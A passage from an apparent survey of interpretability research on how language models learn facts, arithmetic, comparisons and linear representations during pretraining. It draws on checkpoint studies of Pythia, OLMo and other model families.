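The model may have kept learning facts after the early plateau in English. The test asks mainly about well-documented subjects, and scores on a test of rarer facts could keep rising for much longer. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked newly learned and forgotten facts over intervals of 20,000 steps and found the highest share of newly learned facts in the last interval. It also found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot.

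### Which heads and layers take part

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked the components involved in recall across 40 checkpoints of an OLMo-7B model, from 20 to 838 billion training tokens, and in the finished model. They tested the model on 160 facts. Accuracy first reached 80% at step 25,000 (105 billion tokens) on questions whose answer was a place, language or sport, and at step 70,000 (294 billion tokens) on questions whose answer was a person's name, such as the director of a film. By about step 70,000, the right name was usually among the model's ten most probable answers, though not always ranked first.

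The researchers traced which components contributed substantially to each prediction, then sorted them by whether they contributed to text in general, to the names of subjects and answers, to a type of relation, or only to particular answers. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads appeared first and mostly kept their roles. Heads specific to particular answers increased from 11 to 99 but changed often. Only about a fifth of the heads that had this role at either step 200,000 or the end of training had it at both points.

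This turnover happened over the 1.9 trillion tokens of training between those two checkpoints. It shows that recall, like subject–verb agreement in Pythia, can remain accurate while the heads involved change, but it doesn't show that heads swap roles from one week of training to the next.

The feed-forward layers looked more stable. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may result from their method, which treated each layer as one unit and used a stricter threshold for feed-forward layers than for heads. A whole layer can look general even if its individual neurons are specialised and changing.

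### Dating a single fact

Models of different sizes can learn the same fact at very different points in training, and a model can lose a fact it has learned. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026), a browser tool for viewing predictions across checkpoints, gives examples from three Pythia models.

| Model | "The capital of Japan is the city of" → "Tokyo" | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" → "Paris" |
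|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | First ranked top at step 72,000 | Never ranked top |
| Pythia-70M | First ranked top at step 8,000 | Never ranked top |
| Pythia-160M | First ranked top at step 32,000 | Ranked top at step 32,000, third at the end |

In the 70M model, "Tokyo" ranked first at only 10 of 38 checkpoints. It lost that position for most of the time between steps 12,000 and 56,000, when its probability fell as low as 3%, and its final probability was 8%. The difference between 3% and 8% is about 1 nat, as much as two exposures add in the invented example above. A correct answer with such a low probability can easily gain or lose the top rank as training continues, so these dates are weak evidence of when the model stored the fact. One run per size and two prompts are also too few to show how model size affects timing.

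Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the format of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice, on 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They examined cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and could handle a second format for at least a quarter of the facts. In 47.9% of the testable cases, the model could not retrieve the fact in the second format by the expected checkpoint. The result was similar at stricter and looser cut-offs.

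This is more than an inability to answer by letter, since the model could already handle the second format for other facts. Similarly, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. The loss curve did not show this gap. Fine-tuning may differ from pretraining, but a claim about when a model learned a fact clearly needs to specify the question used to test it.

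### Why the average can be smooth

Suppose that a model recalls a fact as soon as it has seen it 1,000 times, and ignore forgetting. The timing of each jump then depends only on how common the fact is:

| The fact appears once every | The model recalls it after |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| 10 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| 100 million tokens | 100 billion tokens |
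| 1 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |

The shape of a test's average score curve depends on the test's mix of facts as much as on how the model learns any of them. If the facts are spread evenly across this frequency range on a logarithmic scale, the average rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If most of the facts are common, the average rises early and then levels off, as it did in English for OLMo-7B.

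Averages can also hide differences between groups of facts. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, split benchmark questions by how much their probability varied between models trained on web pages from different years. In Pythia and OLMo, the stable and variable groups started at about the same accuracy. By the end of training, the variable group was ahead in 34 of 36 comparisons across six models and six benchmarks. Differences in difficulty explained part of the gap, which shrank from 7.3 points to 3.7 when they adjusted for the questions' average probability.

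The overall loss is even less informative about rare facts, because frequent facts contribute more to it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) points out that if the model has already learned the frequent facts, a delay in learning rare ones hardly changes the loss.

All facts depend on the same recall machinery. If it formed suddenly after a model had already seen many facts often enough to store them, accuracy on all of those facts should rise together, and average accuracy would jump. In the biography experiments with equal frequencies, average accuracy did plateau and then rise. In natural text, a model can build the machinery on very common facts while most others are still too rare to recall, so the average need not jump even if the machinery forms quickly. The change would be easier to detect in a set of facts with similar frequencies, tested at closely spaced checkpoints early in training.

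## Does arithmetic arrive suddenly?

In models trained on ordinary text, the parts that arithmetic depends on seem to develop gradually. These models add and subtract by combining many narrow rules, and their internal representations of numbers also form slowly. Scores can still rise sharply, because a model gets a sum right only when enough of its rules favor the correct answer. In a related task, judging which of two things is larger, models change strategy during training.

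### An example from finished models

Arithmetic became the standard example of a sudden ability largely because of the GPT-3 models. The largest could usually add three-digit numbers, while the smaller ones nearly always failed. But these were separate, finished models, so the results can't show how quickly any one of them learned addition. Exact-match scoring also made the differences between sizes look sharper than they were.

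Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that the shape of a score curve can't show whether an ability is emergent. They look instead for a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour, and note that most abilities reported as emergent have not been tested for one. Researchers have traced a mechanism for simple arithmetic, but it is not very compact.

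### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models' tokenizers encode each whole number up to a limit as a single token (about 520 in Pythia-6.9B and 1,000 in Llama 3 8B), so a model must produce the answer in one step instead of digit by digit.

A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward layers raise the scores of possible answers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. A neuron might respond when one of the numbers or the answer falls within a certain range, has certain digits, or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number.

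One neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 in subtraction. The table combines this rule with two invented rules of similar kinds and gives each candidate answer to 226 − 68 one point for every rule it satisfies.

| Rule | 155 | 158 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
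| Total | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, and none of them requires the exact answer in advance. Subtracting about 70 from about 230 gives the range. The last digits, 6 and 8, show that the answer ends in 8, and the remainders of 226 and 68 (1 and 2) give its remainder. In a real model, the rules differ in strength and many more of them contribute to each calculation.

To test whether the neurons matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all those that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and generally by less on other sums. The remaining accuracy suggests that the rules overlap, so others can partly make up for a missing one. The model made mistakes because the rules together raised the score of the correct answer slightly less than usual, not because fewer rules applied.

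These findings may not extend to models that represent each digit as a separate token. Such a model could, in principle, use something closer to the column method that children learn.

### The rules across Pythia's checkpoints

Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens) from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Among the neurons that followed a rule at the end, the share already following that rule rose gradually. Each checkpoint also had some neurons that later stopped following their rule, but the ones that lasted accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so the model probably wasn't relying on a different method earlier in training.

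This is good evidence that the mechanism grew steadily after step 23,000, but not that the ability first appeared gradually. Step 23,000 (48 billion tokens) was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the analysis doesn't cover the change from failing to succeeding. The gradual rise is also an average over thousands of neurons, each of which could have acquired its rule quickly.

### How steady progress can produce a sharp rise

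If a model had only the first two rules in the table, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. Adding the third rule would break the tie. A model's answer to a sum can therefore go from wrong to right when the model gains one rule, even though it already had most of the rules it needed.

Accuracy over many sums can also rise sharply. Suppose that a fixed number of rules could help with each sum, that the model gets the sum right if it has learned at least 60% of them, and that it learns each rule independently. The table shows the expected accuracy.

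| Share of all rules learned | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 10 rules per sum | 17% | 38% | 63% | 85% |
| Accuracy with 100 rules per sum | 0% | 3% | 54% | 99% |

With 100 rules per sum, accuracy rises from 3% to 99% while the share of rules learned rises only from 50% to 70%. Chance differences between sums matter less when each sum depends on many rules, so most sums reach the cut-off at about the same time. The more small parts a skill has, the more abruptly its score can rise, even if the model learns the parts at a steady rate. The real rules are not independent or equally strong. The checkpoints that Nikankin and colleagues analysed also start too late to show whether Pythia's accuracy rose in this way.

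### How representations of numbers form

A rule about last digits needs a representation of numbers that repeats every ten. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for such periodic features in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the embeddings vary with a given period, and trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They corrected the probes' accuracy for guessing:

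κ = (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

An accuracy of 87% on last digits, for example, gives a κ of about 0.86.

The two measures can disagree. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial embedding that places each number n on a line:

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

| Number | Position if B = 0.03 | Position if B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15.03 | 46 |
| 14 | 20.03 | 51 |
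| 993 | 17.97 | 3,084 |
| 994 | 22.97 | 3,089 |

The signal with a period of ten is equally strong in both columns. If B is 0.03, all numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and all numbers ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23, so a linear probe can separate them. If B is 31, the last digits alternate along the line, and no linear probe can do much better than guessing.

A strong Fourier signal is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits. Even the frequencies of numbers in ordinary text have a strong Fourier signal, presumably because people like round numbers. An LSTM trained on the same text as the transformers also had one, but its probes stayed at chance.

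In a transformer with about 300 million parameters, both measures for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 rose smoothly during training on 9 billion tokens of web text. The probe result is more relevant here because it shows that the model gradually accumulated usable information about last digits.

Much of this information came from how people use numbers in writing. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each passage with a sequence of numbers from elsewhere, κ for last digits fell from 0.85 to 0.29. When they left the text intact but kept the model from attending to more than one number at a time, κ was 0.45. The model therefore learned both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. Since no single kind of passage contains all the evidence, one would expect the model to learn gradually.

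These features also seem to help with arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained two models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition: the original model and one whose pretraining text had random numbers in place of the real ones. The original learned faster. That difference may not come only from the periodic features, since replacing the real numbers also removed other information.

### A jump in models trained only on addition

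Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, using two seeds and two optimizers (algorithms that update the weights). With numbers of up to nine digits, accuracy on new sums rose smoothly until it was nearly perfect.

With numbers of up to three digits, the outcome depended on the seed and the optimizer. One run with the AdamW optimizer learned its training sums first, and its accuracy on new sums jumped later, at around 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, a pattern called grokking. The AdamW run with the other seed never learned to add new pairs of numbers.

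The difference probably comes from the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits. In 654,321 + 500,900, the right-hand groups add up to 1,221, so the model has to write 221 and carry 1. Every group in the answer follows the same formula:

output group = (first group + second group + carry) mod 1,000

Here "mod 1,000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. To get these remainders right, the model needs a representation of numbers that wraps round, which encourages features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In the three-digit task, no answer was greater than 999, so nothing wrapped round. The model could use many representations, and which one it learned depended on the seed and the optimizer.

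The jump occurred in only one of four runs, on a set of about 500,000 sums that the model went through roughly 1,000 times. Ordinary pretraining rarely repeats text that often. The experiment shows that a model can learn arithmetic suddenly under some conditions, but it is weak evidence that models such as Pythia do.

### The order of school-level skills

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of Pythia-12B on a wider range of skills, with problems generated for 44 skills from the US school curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. At step 28,000 (59 billion tokens), the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By step 57,000 (120 billion tokens), it got 37% of these problems right, and its best skills also included solving simple word problems with numbers up to 20, a first-grade skill. Around the middle of training, it began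 to do well at calculating squares, cubes and other powers, a sixth-grade skill.

Powers do not fit the school order, because the model never reached 30% accuracy on most of the skills from lower grades. But a skill's grade is only a rough guide to how hard it is for language models. The finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 78% on sixth-grade problems and 59% on fifth-grade ones.

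Early checkpoints of Pythia-12B also often repeated the question instead of answering it, so some of the improvement in mathematics came from learning to respond at all. Only seven skills finished at 30% accuracy or above, so the model is too weak to show much about the order in which the other skills are learned.

Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes the same researchers' work with Olmo checkpoints. Skills tended to appear in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra, although the training text was not arranged by difficulty. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar progression within arithmetic, with addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division.

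This correlation doesn't show that models build later skills on earlier ones, as pupils following a curriculum are meant to. Schools generally teach easier problems first, and a steadily improving model would probably also get them right first. To test for a dependency, researchers would need to remove or delay an earlier skill and see whether this impairs the later one.

### Which of two things is larger?

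The question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" requires recalling two areas and comparing them. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* examines three strategies that a model might use:

- **Frequency:** choose the name that has appeared more often in the training text. This gives France, with about 212 million mentions to Brazil's 67 million.
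- **Position:** always choose the first name in the question, or always the last.
- **Value:** choose the country with the larger area, which is Brazil.

At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a regression to the model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first name = a + b × log(count₁ ÷ count₂) + c × log(value₁ ÷ value₂)

Each count is the number of times a name had appeared up to that checkpoint. Because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, the constant a captures the preference for a position. They judged each strategy's importance by how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices without it.

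They first trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of web text, mixed with different amounts of sentences that correctly compared countries' areas.

| Share of comparison sentences | Frequency | Position | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end of training | Never learned |
| 0.1% | Same | Shorter phase | From about step 2,500 |
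| 1% | Same | No such phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase depended on how unevenly the country names appeared, and hardly at all on the number of comparison sentences. When the researchers chose training text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the phase was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the data themselves. However, choosing different passages also changed the topics, which may have contributed.

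The main experiments used the same set of countries for training and testing, in sentences with the same wording. The small models could therefore have memorised some comparisons instead of recalling and comparing the two countries' areas.

OLMo 2 models, which had no added comparison sentences, went through the phases in the same order. On the question about countries' areas, the 1B and 7B models stayed in the position phase and never learned to use the true values. The 13B model began to use them after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion.

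The frequency phase was not just an early form of knowledge about size. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so choosing the more common name is a reasonable guess when the question asks for the larger one. The researchers also asked which item was smaller, for nine kinds of comparison that included films and universities. The more common name is usually wrong in these tasks, yet at 9 billion tokens frequency was the best predictor of the 32B model's choices in eight of the nine.

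The researchers reran the first 1,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training because its earliest public checkpoints come too late to show the start of this phase. On most of the tasks, frequency was already the main influence within 200 steps.

Pythia kept accumulating arithmetic rules of the same kind, at least after step 23,000. In the entity comparisons, one strategy for choosing between names largely replaced another. Average accuracy can hide this change, as it can with subject–verb agreement, because a model that always chooses the first name gets exactly half the questions right when every pair appears in both orders.

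The new strategy did not completely replace the old one. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more common name. It is also unclear how quickly the larger models changed strategy, because the tested checkpoints were far apart by the time the 13B and 32B models began to use the true values.

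## When do linear representations of truth, place and relations form?

Linear representations form at different times for different properties. In Pythia, broad word categories become readable within about 4 billion tokens, while the signal that separates true from false contexts grows for most of training. In OLMo, a factual relation becomes linear once its subjects and objects have appeared together often enough, whatever the stage of training. Nobody seems to have tracked the best-known examples, representations of places and dates, across checkpoints. Representations sometimes, but not always, form before the behaviour they could support.

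### Reading a property and using it

A model represents a property linearly if a weighted sum of its activations gives the property's value. For example, if the activations contained only two numbers instead of thousands, latitude might be 10 times the first number plus 20 times the second.

| City | First number | Second number | Predicted latitude | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2 | 2 | 60° N | 60° N |
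| Cairo | 1 | 1 | 30° N | 30° N |
| Nairobi | 2 | −1 | 0° | 1° S |
| Sydney | −1 | −1.2 | 34° S | 34° S |

Latitude corresponds to a direction: adding 1 to the first number and 2 to the second moves a city 50 degrees north. Neither number gives the latitude by itself. Oslo and Nairobi, for example, have the same first number. For a yes-or-no property such as truth, the probe also needs a cut-off. If true statements were at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and false ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0), no straight line could separate them, so the activations would contain the information but not represent it linearly.

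A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers can also shift the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Maps and dates in finished models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the names of about 40,000 places around the world. They also trained probes for places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, and the dates of artworks and news headlines. In the 70B Llama 2 model, the world probe had an R² of 0.91, which means it explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it was not trained on. R² was 0.84 for historical figures but only 0.36 for New York. Pythia models did worse than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama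 2 on 2 trillion. That would mean the representations improve with training, but the two model families also differ in other ways.

A probe can produce a map even if the model doesn't encode one. If the activations record only which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's latitude and get most places roughly right. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The average error for the 70B model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. This suggests that the model encodes more than country labels, though labels for larger regions could produce a similar result.

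Some of this geography may come from which words occur together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found place coordinates even in static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Removing the directions associated with country names worsened the probe's predictions more than removing those of comparable random words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proved that regular co-occurrence patterns produce such geometry in word-embedding models. In one such pattern, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them.

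No published study seems to follow these place and date probes across checkpoints. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) applied the world probe to models of many sizes, which doesn't show when the representation forms during a single training run. Pythia's public checkpoints would make such a study feasible. It would need an untrained network for comparison, because in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) a probe for the coordinates of Manhattan intersections had an R² of 0.99 in the trained model and about 0.5 in a randomly initialized one.

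The closest evidence on timing comes from the word categories that He and colleagues tracked in the readout. In Pythia-1B, 35 categories, such as animals, became decodable between steps 128 and 2,000, with a median of step 512 (1.1 billion tokens). Thirty-three of them made their largest gain in this period, compared with about five expected by chance. But recognising a broad category takes much less information than placing a city on a map.

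### A frequency threshold for relations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when a whole relation becomes linear, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. They approximated the model's computation as

o ≈ W × s + b

where s is the vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). W and b are the same for every musician. The researchers calculated them from the model's own derivatives on eight examples, so W approximates what the model does rather than what a separate probe has learned.

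They then used W to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead. A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed, and Merullo and colleagues considered a relation almost perfectly linear if it scored above 0.9. This score is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the edits change the model's output.

At eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, they counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence. Causality was consistently high once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. They tested only the final version of GPT-J, a 6B model, where the threshold was about 2,000. The stage of training made little difference, since relations above the threshold were very likely to be linear even at 41 billion tokens. A relation whose pairs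 appear together once every 100 million tokens on average would reach the threshold after about 100 billion tokens in OLMo-7B and 400 billion in OLMo-1B.

These thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they don't measure how many exposures a single fact needs. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, since that would require retraining models on altered data. Common relations might also be easier to represent linearly for other reasons. The experiment can't measure how quickly the most common relations became linear, because the first checkpoint came at 41 billion tokens.

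A regression trained on OLMo also supports the link between linearity and frequency. It estimated how often objects appear in the training data from measures of linearity and the probabilities of the right answers. When it was applied to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the probabilities.

### How true and false statements separate

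*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that finished models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, and that probes trained on larger models generalised better to new kinds of statement. The probes don't create this linear structure, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports AUC scores of 0.50 to 0.58 for a randomly initialised Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 for the trained model. AUC is the probability that the probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

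Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models learn to track truth because false statements tend to occur together. A model that recognises one false statement can then predict that more will follow. To study this, they trained small transformers on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. The attributes in each sequence were either both correct or both random.

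In the simplest version, the model memorises which attribute belongs to each subject, then compares the attribute it expects with the one it finds. After "France, Rome", it adds up

−[France] + [Paris] + [Italy] − [Rome]

The first two terms come from "France" and the last two from "Rome". After "France, Paris", the sum is −[France] + [Paris] + [France] − [Paris], so all four terms cancel. A false statement therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one.

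The next operation, layer normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length, so the other components shrink more after a false statement. Suppose all the terms have strength 1, the model averages over the two tokens, and the vector has two other components of length 1. Its squared length is then 2 for a true statement and 3 for a false one. After rescaling to length 1, each of the other components has length 0.71 for a true statement and 0.58 for a false one, so a linear probe with a cut-off between these values can separate true statements from false ones. The same rescaling makes the model less confident in its memorised answer for the second subject after a false statement, which lowers the loss.

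When 99% of the sequences were true, a one-layer model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but the truth signal appeared abruptly only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after false statements. According to a formula that Ravfogel and colleagues derive, tracking truth lowers the loss by at most 0.056 nats per prediction with this mixture, which may help explain the delay. Making false statements even rarer delayed the signal further.

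They also tested Pythia-6.9B with four factual statements at a time, preceded by either true or false ones. The last column shows how much more uncertain (higher in entropy) the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones.

| Step | Facts recalled | Truth probe (AUC) | Added uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
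| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Recall rose fastest at first, but the truth signal began its gradual growth well before recall levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, so the small model shows one possible mechanism rather than the one Pythia uses. The probe's AUC was 0.38 at step 0, where it should be about 0.5, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise.

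Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, ran truth probes on all 360 checkpoints of Amber. Probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. They also took the direction from false to true answers at a checkpoint halfway through training and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. This raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, slightly more than a direction taken from the chat model did (70%). A useful truth direction existed by the halfway point, though the model may not have been using it yet.

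### When probe accuracy stops rising

A probe's accuracy can reach its maximum so early in pretraining that it can't reflect later changes. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on four kinds of sentence pair at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart.

| Difference within the pair | Step at which probe accuracy reaches 70% | Accuracy using only the words |
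|---|---|---|
| One moral word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 1,000 | 86% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning from context (lying "to protect" or "to humiliate") | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammaticality | 6,000 | 59% |

The order matches how well a simple classifier does using only the words in the sentences, so it may reflect how easy each dataset is rather than when the model learns each concept. One test gives better evidence that the model learned to combine words. Reblitz-Richardson trained the contextual moral probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. The probe's accuracy rose from 55% at the start to about 82% by step 9,000, compared with about 60% for the word-based classifier.

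A probe's accuracy on single moral words reached 94% by step 4,000 (about 8 billion tokens) and then hardly changed. To look for later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much noise it took to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. That amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, so the representation seemed to become less robust.

However, most of that change was an artefact of activation size, because the same amount of noise matters more when activations are small. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this, the tolerance rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. The evidence therefore supports the early saturation well, but not the later change in robustness.

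Measuring robustness can still reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. In a fine-tuning experiment, models trained on different texts had nearly the same probe accuracy, but the one trained on repeated moral statements was less robust to noise. Correcting for activation size reduced this difference to about a third of its original size and left it only just statistically significant.

### Expansion and compression

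The overall shape of the activations also changes during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions they effectively occupy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

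In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, the activations first collapsed onto a few directions during the learning-rate warm-up, when the models produced repetitive text. They then spread across two or three times as many directions, while the models' predictions increasingly matched short word sequences in the training data. Finally, the variance concentrated in fewer directions again, and accuracy on factual questions improved. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

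These phases coincide with changes in behaviour, but effective rank doesn't show what the activations encode. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B, accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%. When they removed those ten directions instead, accuracy was 85%. So the information needed for the answers was mostly in directions with less variance.

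Some aspects of the geometry settle early. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) used a text's linguistic features to predict how many directions the activations occupy around that text. In the middle layer of Apertus, the predictions were about as accurate after 210 billion training tokens (R² of 0.45) as after 15 trillion (0.44).

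### Do representations come before behaviour?

Probes often succeed earlier in training than the model does. As described earlier, a probe could read the subject's number from Pythia-6.9B before the model chose the right verb. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) also found, for eight tasks including addition and sorting, that a probe could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it.

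Some of this lead comes from the test, since a probe learns from labelled examples while the model depends on its own readout. The lead also isn't universal. In Pythia-6.9B, false context already made predictions less certain at step 3,000, when the truth probe was only slightly better than chance.

Merullo and colleagues' edits are better evidence because they change the model's answers. For most relations, linearity and accuracy rose together. At one checkpoint, however, 65% of the edits succeeded for the relation between foods and countries, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly, so the linear structure was ahead of recall. For stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average, OLMo-7B answered 84% correctly although only 44% of the edits worked.

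## How consistent are order and timing across model sizes, seeds and families?

Models of different sizes and families learn simple tasks in broadly the same order, but the amount of text they need varies. Among models trained on the same data, loss often predicts ability better than model size or the number of training tokens does, though predictions based on loss can still be wrong. Changing the random seed usually has little effect on average results, but on some tasks models succeed with some seeds and fail with others.

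### Order, tokens and loss

Two models could learn skills in the same order, after the same number of tokens, or at the same loss. The table shows made-up points at which skills emerge in a large and a small model.

| Task | Large model (rank) | Small model (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 2B tokens (1) | 3B tokens (1) | 0 |
| Forming plurals | 10B (2) | 30B (2) | 0 |
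| Translating French words | 40B (3) | 200B (4) | 1 |
| Naming capital cities | 50B (4) | 150B (3) | 1 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 200B (5) | 700B (5) | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With five tasks and squared rank differences that sum to 2, Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The small model needed up to five times as much text as the large one, but this doesn't affect ρ, which depends only on the order.

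Larger models normally reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so a skill that always appeared at the same loss would appear after fewer tokens in larger models. If it instead always appeared after the same number of tokens, larger models would have a lower loss at that point. A skill can appear at both about the same loss and the same token count across model sizes only while the models' losses are still close together.

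### The Implicit Curriculum study

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order and learn composite skills after the simpler skills they combine. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both adding "-ing" and capitalizing. They defined a task's emergence point as the first checkpoint at which the model got more than 80% of answers exactly right.

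The models tested were from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Pythia families, plus LLM360's Amber and Crystal, and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper's text describes nine models, but the main comparison has ten (45 pairs), including Pythia-2.8B. A supplementary analysis uses nine models (36 pairs) and compares up to 107 tasks per pair, although the suite has 91.

The tasks emerged roughly in this order:

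| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying | "gTpigTHK" → "gTpigTHK" |
| Simple string operations, finding facts in a passage, resolving pronouns | "b" → "B" |
| Logic | Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a rule and a fact |
| World knowledge | "Afghanistan" → "Kabul" |
| Multi-step arithmetic and complex reasoning | "3 + 4, then multiply by 2" → "14" |

Rank correlations between models in the order they acquired skills ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Models of similar size often agreed more closely than models of the same family. For example, OLMo 2 1B had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B but only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B. This agreement across families is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on one developer's training data.

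Part of the agreement comes from tasks that models never learned, which Liu and colleagues placed together at the end of the list. If two models learn five tasks in unrelated orders and both fail to learn another five, the five unlearned tasks tie for last place in both models, and the correlation over all ten is 0.86. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks end with reversing the letters of a word, and models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. Similar models also tend to fail the same tasks, which may be why size mattered so much.

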